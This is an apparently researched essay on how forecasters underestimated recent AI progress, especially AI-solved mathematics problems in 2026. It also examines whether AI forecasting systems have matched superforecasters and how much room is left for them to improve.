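The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a permanent panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, later compared its forecasts and several others with actual progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

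Superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists expected the METR time horizon, measured at 80% success instead of 50%, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but his forecasts for FrontierMath were still too low. He predicted a score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

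Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well. He came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new predictions. Company leaders also have a reason to sound optimistic, since they are raising money. If they were close to right in this period, they may have known more, or they may have been optimistic regardless and progress happened to be fast.

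*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was widely seen as extreme. It describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research during 2027. The project's own assessment, which Todd cites, is that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about 27 to 34 months. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion a year.

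Naam considers the scenario much too fast. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of research task that AI could do reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. The two assessments use different measures, and revenue and test scores can rise quickly while reliability on messy work lags. Todd adds that the scenario was the course its authors thought most likely, but that their median dates were later, so they roughly expected the world to run somewhat behind it. The boldest part of the forecast, about AI doing the research in 2027, can't be scored yet.

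### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and people had solved one by the time of the survey.

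AI solved another less than two years later. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that as late as January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who closely follows AI's progress in his field, said current models could solve roughly contest-level problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points on a flat surface. In August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on problems where nobody had improved the main result for at least ten years.

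In September, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down. The system proved that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

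On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The results cover 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single standard prompt, and the average success took about as much computing as three hours with OpenAI's best public product.

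One of these results was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof that Hilbert had hoped to live to see came on 20 November 2026 from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean. *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

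In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) measured how unusual this was. He ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. Binder also tested the idea that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement, and the data did not support it. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past ten years.

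### What forecasters expected in mathematics

The researchers gave 2054 as their median date, so they did not rule out an earlier solution. If the chance had been the same every year, that median would imply about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, which is similar to the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold. Todd's own forecast on the LEAP panel was 7% by the end of 2027.

Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were also much too late, even after the October results. thezvi records in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that as late as July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s. Just before Alpöge announced his, they expected one in about 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao said 35 days before the announcement that a proof would need something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the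 Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even October's partial result in his lifetime.

Yet in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, published in December 2025, Tao had predicted that within a few years AI would work through thousands of conjectures and solve many at once, including a few famous ones. Ten months later OpenAI did almost exactly this. Tao was right about how AI would be used but wrong about the date of one result, which fits the difference between forecasting a total and forecasting a single event.

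A few people did forecast a single event well. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. The press later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved that problem about two months later than he had said. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Litt $200 at even odds that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. A writer called Myk published a story in July 2026 in which the hypothesis is settled on 21 November, one day after the real announcement. In the same story, somebody overturns one of the best-established theorems in computer science the following February, so the date was probably luck. When thousands of people make guesses, some will be right by chance.

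The LEAP panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. The median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. His 2027 figure was so low because the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute recognized the solution, which its rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. Nobody had published a solution by the end of 2025, so the answer for 2027 will be no.

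Mayland will therefore get an excellent score for saying that AI would almost certainly not solve a Millennium problem by 2027, although AI had solved two by the end of 2026. He answered the question correctly as written, but the score won't measure how well he foresaw progress in AI. The 2030 question has a similar weakness. Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, has said that the institute's rules date from before AI, and *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

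### Forecasts that ran too fast

People have often expected AI to change ordinary life sooner than it did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2026. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. The LEAP panel estimated that, at the end of 2024, driverless cars of any make provided about 0.27% of taxi rides booked through apps in the United States.

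Forecasters on recent panels mostly avoided this mistake. Todd writes that he and most others correctly expected little effect on employment or total economic output by now. But the AI Digest's forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did. Some of those with the highest forecasts had thought AI would be visibly taking jobs by then.

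The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of this pattern, quoted by Epoch AI, is that AI becomes more impressive as fast as the optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expect. Revenue is an exception, because businesses bought AI faster than even the optimists had forecast. This is compatible with the economy as a whole having barely changed, because $100 billion a year is a lot of revenue for two companies but only about 0.3% of US output.

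Mayland argues that AI gains abilities faster than people put them to use. His example was driverless taxis, which need permission from one city after another. He forecast that they would provide 2.2% of US rides in 2027 by doubling the 2024 figure every year, while the experts' median forecast was 7.3%. If his forecast is closer, the same caution that made superforecasters' predictions of test scores too low will have made their predictions about taxis more accurate.

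### One surprise or several

The simplest explanation for the bad forecasts of 2022 is that language models improved more than forecasters expected, which raised the scores on all the tests together. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and well before the first reasoning models. If so, the four misses in the tournament should count as closer to one, because they share a cause.

The four results were connected. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The connection makes the chance higher, but it cannot exceed 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which was their figure for AI winning Olympiad gold and the lowest of the four. It would reach that limit only if every future in which AI won gold also brought the other three results. The superforecasters were therefore either very unlucky or badly calibrated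 about AI. For the experts, the same calculation gives a chance between 1 in 500 and about 1 in 12, so ordinary bad luck is a reasonable explanation of their record.

By August 2025, when Todd joined the panel, forecasters knew about reasoning models and AI had already won Olympiad gold. Their forecasts for FrontierMath, revenue and the Millennium problems were still much too low, so a single surprise cannot explain these later errors. Todd thinks he went wrong because progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is sensible when the two are equally likely, but the number will be wrong whichever trend holds, and all the forecasts that depend on the choice will err in the same direction.

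### Base rates in a changing field

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate and adjust it. This works well in politics, where most governments survive the year and most threatened wars do not happen. It also works on many questions about technology, which is partly why assuming no change did so well in the 2022 tournament.

Mayland noted that the seven Millennium problems had been open for an average of roughly a hundred years each and that one had been solved, which is one solution in about 700 problem-years. Six problems over five more years add 30 problem-years, so the base rate gives about a 4% chance that anyone would solve one of them by 2030. Mayland's forecast was much higher, at 40%, mainly because he took account of what Hassabis had said. The panel's median of about 20% suggests that many others also went above the base rate, but by less.

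The base rate accurately described how fast human mathematicians solve such problems, but it contained no information about a system that could set 10,000 agents to work for four days. By Binder's count, fewer than 32 of the top 100 problems were solved between 1992 and 2025, which is less than one a year. At that rate, 32 solutions in six months would have been practically impossible, so bad luck cannot explain the forecasting error. The process that produced solutions had changed, and more data about the old process would not have improved the forecast.

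When a field is changing, trends are a better starting point than base rates, but they need to be measured on the right scale. Todd says he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as large an improvement as one from 10% to 20%. Percentage points make improvements at low scores look small, so a common remedy is to track the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. At that rate, the score would reach about 91% nine months later, in September 2026, and the actual score was 94%.

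However, this success depends on where the trend starts. If we start from the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, the odds only about doubled during 2025, and the same method predicts about 55%. Both starting points were defensible, so a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have used the right scale and still been almost 40 points too low.

Cotra's best-known forecast went wrong in a similar way. In 2020 she estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, and how fast the available computing power was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with getting the hard parts right, including the importance of computing power, but finds her central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. Such forecasts are very sensitive to the growth rate. If training needs a million times more computing power than is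 available, reaching that amount takes about twenty years if the supply doubles annually, but only about ten if it quadruples.

### Whether forecasters could have corrected the error

Forecasters who are always wrong in the same direction should be able to improve by adjusting their forecasts the other way. On this view, the recent record is encouraging for forecasting, because so many of the wrong forecasts were too low.

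Forecasts of AI have not always erred in the same direction, though. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A careful person reviewing such forecasts in 1990 would have learned to add decades to any predicted date for AI. Anyone still doing that in 2022 would have made worse forecasts than people who didn't. Forecasters can correct for a past bias only if it lasts, and they have to judge whether it will.

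The evidence of a lasting bias is also weaker than it looks from the number of wrong forecasts. Forecasts made at the same time tend to be wrong for the same reason, so those of 2022, 2025 and 2026 amount to perhaps three independent tests. An unbiased forecaster would be too low on all three one time in eight.

Memorable surprises make the bias look larger. People remember Olympiad gold and the Riemann hypothesis because they happened. Forecasts of any event that happens must rise towards 100% at some stage, so in hindsight they always seem to have started too low. A fair test must use questions chosen in advance, including those about things that did not happen. The 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel meet this condition, unlike lists of bad predictions about mathematics.

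Suppose somebody had learned from the tournament that people underestimate AI, and had added ten percentage points to the AI Digest survey's median forecast for each of the four tests scored in percentages. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved by ten points each, but those for FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified would have worsened by almost as much. The average error would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8, because these forecasters were already optimistic about AI and had little general bias to correct. The same correction would have helped the LEAP panel's forecasts a good deal, but it would have worsened forecasts of driverless taxis or the cost of hydrogen in earlier years.

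So the bias seems limited to certain groups and questions. Superforecasters and AI researchers as a whole underestimated how well AI would do on hard tests. People who followed the field closely made one-year forecasts that were nearly calibrated, except about revenue.

Forecasts that change in a predictable direction are a better sign of correctable error. Someone who expects to bring a date forward next month ought to bring it forward today. According to thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in December 2024, when he said that people who believed AI would one day prove the Riemann hypothesis should react now instead of waiting for it to happen. In November 2026, many people shortened their forecasts after METR reported faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought most of them were right to do so but should have done it months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had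 already been describing the same speed-up.

Forecasters who react quickly to new results risk overreacting. In the week after the Riemann proof, betting odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. thezvi thinks that 5% was too low but that the jump was an overreaction. The forecasters who saw o3's score on FrontierMath also overreacted slightly.

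### What nobody could have known

Some of the error may have been unavoidable, but that does not justify a confident forecast. If nobody could know when AI would win Olympiad gold, a good forecaster would have spread the probability over many years and given 2025 more than 2.3%. Unpredictability explains why forecasts are far from the result, but not why the result falls outside the range forecasters thought likely much more often than they expected.

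The mathematics was perhaps easier to foresee than it looked. Keating said that October's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis uses many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never put together. Popper's argument doesn't apply to ideas that already exist, so somebody could in principle have listed that combination as promising. But Keating's first impression of the full proof was that it uses something completely different.

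The date of the Navier–Stokes result was harder to forecast, because even the people who produced it had little warning. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August 2026 and immediately saw that it was unusually good at mathematics. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and decided to try all of them. It also gave the agents some problems it expected to be easier, including one about a fluid without internal friction, which the agents "surprised us" by solving. The researchers moved more of the agents to Navier–Stokes only after that, and the agents solved it on 5 September.

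An outsider who studied every public model that summer could not have seen the most useful evidence, the new model's performance in its first days of training. OpenAI had that evidence about a week before it had the proof. It decided to try the problem then because of a rumour. If it had ignored the rumour, the proof might have come some weeks later or from another company, and forecasters who had said 2054 would have been wrong by almost the same amount.

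## How well AI systems forecast world events, and how much room is left above humans

By 2026 the best AI systems could forecast elections, wars and prices about as accurately as the best people. Researchers can therefore test whether people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If they were, AI forecasters should stop improving soon after reaching the human level, and a superintelligence would forecast such events only slightly better than people do.

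### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines the method of Cassi AI, a company whose system led the institute's rankings in July 2026:

1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
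2. The system looks for up-to-date information and throws out what is old or irrelevant.
3. Several language models read what is left, and each gives a probability with its reasons.
4. Another model examines the reasoning and produces the final probability.

Combining forecasts helps even if you simply average them. Suppose one model gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 80%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the 70% forecast is again 0.01 better than the average of the two scores. The more the models disagree, the larger this gain.

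In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tests an AI forecaster made by the company FutureSearch. He asks it whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040, the goal of a new charitable project. Within two minutes, the system had set three subagents to work on parts of the question and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Its explanation was that somebody would have to find a treatment that works against more than 200 viruses, get it approved in time, and persuade people to use it regularly against a mild illness. If four such steps each have an even chance, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%.

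A rival system, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that the AI systems reason much like a skilled person, but it is weaker evidence that the answer is right, because all three may have relied on the same facts.

AI forecasters are faster than human ones. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen describes its system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. The system can do in half an hour what would take a person a week. Developers can also give an AI only the information available on some past date, ask it about events since then, and see which instructions produce the best forecasts. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened. The method misleads developers if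 the AI learned the outcomes in training, so contests on future events are a better test.

Most of an AI forecaster's skill seems to come from its underlying language model. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that a good forecasting procedure improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. In an early 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven AI forecasters that used the same model with different search tools, and their scores were similar.

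### Measuring AI against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, has 500 questions in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from regularly updated figures such as share prices, interest rates and counts of violent events. The other half are market questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement because many concern one-off events. Doing well on dataset questions mostly takes looking up a lot of data, which suits a machine.

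Forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so comparing their raw Brier scores would be unfair. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, as Dominus explains in *The Copier Line* (2026), it subtracts the market's own Brier score, using the price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market gave an event a 70% chance and it happened, the market scores 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04, or −0.05 after the adjustment. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then converts the average into an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50.

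In July 2026 the institute reported that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Researchers usually call a difference real only if the p-value is below 0.05. Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and the institute said only that AI had "likely" reached parity.

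On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. AI had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 entries were ahead of them in early results.

### Old human forecasts and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the institute was comparing the latest AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters had answered once, working largely alone. Normally they discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, and experiments have found that teams are more accurate than individuals. By Dominus's count, there were 39 superforecasters, and only 57 of their market questions had an outcome by August 2026, so their score is uncertain. The institute acknowledged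 that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

The index can mislead. In April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026), the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system scored 75.8. By 10 August, the superforecasters had fallen to 75.6 without making any new forecasts, while Cassi's system scored about 76.6. Dominus traced the superforecasters' fall to the conversion formula, which lowers the index when the pool of questions gets harder. But AI had also improved, with the best system's Brier score going from about 0.020 worse than the superforecasters' in April to about 0.005 better in August.

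Market questions have another weakness, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices, so the model may have done little more than copy them. The superforecasters saw prices too. The institute ran its own simple AI forecasters with and without the price. Dominus calculates that they typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so these systems' adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse.

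Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. After allowing for the few that would beat the market by luck, he found that 442 were reliably less accurate and none was reliably more accurate. This test was slightly harder than beating the price in the instructions, because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and had a Brier score about 9% lower.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to passing, and each would pass if tested alone. Dominus thinks it is fair to test these two separately because others had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it already topped the same leaderboard.

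Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of forecasts about US interest rates. An AI forecaster was as accurate as the market, but its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but this one success is weak evidence of greater skill because moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064. The 100% forecast would have received the worst possible score if the central bank had left rates alone.

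An AI forecaster that starts from a market price uses the judgement of everyone who trades in that market. If it is about as accurate as the best human forecasters, we cannot conclude that people and machines have independently reached the same limit of prediction.

### Contests against current forecasters

Contests that collect new human forecasts, such as the Metaculus Cup, avoid the problem of the 2024 baseline. In the Cup, people and AI systems forecast the same few dozen questions over about four months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the Cup that ended in September 2026. The questions included the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Metaculus forecasters had earlier put the chance that an AI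 would win at 15%.

Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning system and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat the systems of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This could mean that expensive methods add little to a good language model, or that Liang was lucky. Luck matters a lot over so few questions. Preseen's system came third in the spring Cup and was around 40th partway through the summer one. The human entrants may not have been the world's best.

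Metaculus runs a more careful comparison between a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question against the Pros, where zero is a tie:

| Season | AI team against Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
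| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from a tie. But Pros took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems individually. A team of all 274 AI forecasters did much worse than the team of ten, at −12.08, so averaging doesn't make up for including many weak forecasters.

Wilson's figures are the best evidence of parity between AI and human forecasters, because the human forecasts were new and came from a team. They also weaken the argument Good Judgment made in July, when it cited the Pros' large leads in earlier seasons. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI as matching or beating top humans on traditional forecasting questions, though not yet on conditional questions, distant events or the progress of AI itself.

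### The case that little room is left

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI forecasters to improve very little from here. Alexander quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible and people are already close to the limit.

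Daniel Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things but only slightly better at forecasting. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, published in his newsletter AGI Friday, he argues that most of the events we want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, so nobody can be better at it than anyone else.

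Reeves bases this on a study he helped to write when many people were excited about prediction markets. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared markets with very simple statistical models. For American football, the crudest model ignored which teams were playing and gave the home team a 58% chance every time. A slightly better one also used each team's last 16 results:

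chance of a home win = 0.58 + (R_home − R_away)/2,

where R is the share of those games that the team won. If the home team had won 12 of 16 and the visitors 4 of 16, the model gives 0.58 + 0.25, or 83%.

The table shows the typical errors. Football errors are in points of winning margin, and film errors are on a logarithmic scale of opening-weekend takings for 97 films. For films, the crudest model predicted the average takings every time, and the simple model used the number of screens and web searches for each film.

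| | Crudest model | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football margin | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Film takings | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets, where people bet large sums or competed for play money, beat the simple models by only 3% for football and 6% for films. In baseball, whose followers analyse huge amounts of data, a simple model was almost as good as the Las Vegas betting market. Goel and colleagues concluded that nearly all the predictive power came from two or three facts, and that there might be severe limits to prediction.

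But two methods can be almost equally accurate and both be far from the limit if they lack the same information. Goel and colleagues checked whether the football market had overlooked something obvious, and found that its predictions did not improve when they added details such as which teams were playing. This shows that traders had already used those details, but leaves open whether a better analysis of, say, the players' health would have helped.

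Reeves's claim is also limited to the next couple of years. He writes that "not even a superintelligence" could do much better than a simple rule in sport, but he acknowledges in a footnote that this may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

### Why politics may leave more room than sport

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the study understates the markets' advantage. In football, a model that used the two teams' records to estimate how good they were cut the typical error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much. Both numbers are small because leagues keep their teams evenly matched.

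Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at games between a team that had mostly been winning and one that had mostly been losing, and the markets' advantage was still small. They also included films because nobody designs a film's takings to be unpredictable. Alexander replies that the "simple" model for films contained a lot of information, because it used the number of screens showing each film. That number separates a blockbuster from a film showing in three cinemas, and it partly reflects the cinemas' own forecasts of how popular each film will be.

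Alexander's main argument is that forecasters have already done much better on subjects other than sport. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets beat that by about 0.04. On Metaculus, where most questions in the comparison are about geopolitics, the Pros beat it by 0.13, about three times as much, so sport is a poor guide to how predictable politics is.

However, the larger improvement comes partly from easy questions. Alexander's example is whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, which almost anyone can answer with 99% confidence. The Pros still have a Brier score of about 0.12, and the comparison with sport does not show how much of that error is irreducible.

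The evidence that skill matters is better in geopolitics. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Skill and effort alone extended the forecast horizon fivefold, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' weather simulations, gaining a few days required measurements ten times more accurate. The Mellers study shows that regular forecasters were far from the limit, but not that another such gain is available.

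AI forecasters also have faults that developers can probably fix. According to Telling the Future, they cannot open some web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes overconfident or misapply the rules of probability. Systems with such obvious faults are unlikely to have reached a fundamental limit, even if their scores already match those of the best people.

Some AI forecasters have made money on prediction markets, which suggests that prices still contain errors. FutureSearch earned 6% in about three months on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. A Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Luck may explain part of this, since traders who lose small stakes rarely make the news. Speed may explain more, since an AI can search hundreds of markets for mispriced bets. The developer told Alexander that he could not repeat the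 result, because his system had already taken the easiest profits and others were now competing for the rest.

### Alexander's anchors

Alexander tried to estimate where AI forecasters might stop improving by supposing that their lead over people will match some earlier advance. He calls these comparisons "anchors" and admits they cannot settle the question. His scale is based on Metaculus results, and some of its reference points are rough estimates. On this scale, always answering 50% scores about −20, the best AI forecasters score about 30, professional superforecasters 35, the world's best team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100.

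His lowest anchor, based on the 2010 study, is that AI will reach 56 if it improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on a "dumb" model. This figure depends heavily on which model counts as dumb. For films, the markets' typical error was 6% lower than the simple model's. The Pros' Brier score of 0.12 corresponds to 35 on the scale, and cutting their typical error by the same 6% would lower the score to about 0.106. If the scale is roughly linear, that adds only six to eight points, for a total of 41 to 43. Getting 56 from the study apparently requires comparing the markets with something much cruder, such as always forecasting 50%.

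Another anchor uses Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters. If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beat earlier superforecasters, it will reach 65. This figure relies on the team's own account of its record, which Alexander calls generous. It also seems to use the top of his range for the best team, which runs from 40 to 50. Earlier superforecasters are at 35, so placing Samotsvety at 50 implies a gain of 15, and another 15 makes 65. Placing the team at 40 implies a gain of 5, which would put AI at only 45. Even if the figures are accurate, the anchor assumes that the next improvement will be as large as the last, although improvements must shrink as forecasters approach a limit.

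A third anchor is chess, where AI beat the human champion in 1997 and kept improving until no person could compete. To use this anchor, we have to estimate how close the best human players were to perfect play, which nobody knows exactly. We also have to assume that forecasting resembles a game in which both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. Reeves would reject that assumption, so the chess anchor cannot persuade anyone who doubts that AI can forecast much better than humans.

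The anchors are guesses about the size of the next advance, not measurements of irreducible uncertainty. They mainly show that a large improvement need not be unprecedented. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best people, and a 30% chance that they will plateau at or slightly above the human level. A summary of his essay puts the gains at perhaps four to twelve percentage points on prediction markets, which could still have enormous practical value.

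### What a plateau would look like

If AI forecasters' scores stop rising, the cause may be how researchers measure them. On market questions, ForecastBench compares forecasters with market prices. Those prices should become more accurate as more traders use AI, so an AI forecaster could improve every year and still do no better relative to the market. Dominus also found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves even a perfect forecaster very little to gain on them.

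A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have room to improve. Suppose an AI gives a 70% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 700 of them happen. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). Another forecaster might notice something that divides the same events into 500 with a 90% chance and 500 with a 50% chance. That forecaster would score 0.09 on the first group and 0.25 on the second, an average of 0.17, so part of the AI's 0.21 was reducible.

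Researchers could therefore test for a limit by taking the events to which the best AI forecaster gave 70% and checking whether any other forecaster, method or source of data can separate the more likely ones from the less likely. If many serious attempts fail, the remaining uncertainty is probably close to irreducible. The evidence would be stronger if AI systems that had not seen market prices independently arrived at similar probabilities. It would be stronger still if language models kept improving at mathematics and programming while their forecasts got no better, because a general slowdown in AI could not then explain the lack of progress in forecasting.

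Such tests need many more questions than researchers have used so far. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters led the market by an average of 0.017, with a 95% range from about 0.002 to 0.035. To confirm that Cassi's system is 0.005 better than the superforecasters, researchers would have to narrow that range to less than a third of its width, which takes more than ten times as many questions. With fewer questions, a small but real improvement could easily look like a plateau.

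Alexander wrote in July 2026 that a year would give a good idea of whether AI forecasters were levelling off, and that two years should be decisive. He put the best systems at about 31 points, improving by 0.9 points a month. At that rate they would pass the Pros, who score about 36, in roughly six months, but would take about 28 months to reach 56 and 38 months to reach 65. Two years should therefore be enough to show whether progress stops near the human level, but not to test the higher ceilings that his anchors suggest.

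## What a superintelligence could know about AI progress that people do not

Skill at ordinary forecasting does not seem to carry over to AI progress. By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best people at predicting elections and prices. Yet according to Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, both groups gave AI only about a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced a proof within months, as Chivers (2026) reported on 8 September in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*.

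Experts disagree about why the forecasts of 2022 to 2026 were too low. Some treat the low forecasts as one large error that may not recur. Others suspect that base rates work badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws works better. If the second group is right, a more intelligent forecaster who still relied on base rates would make the same mistake.

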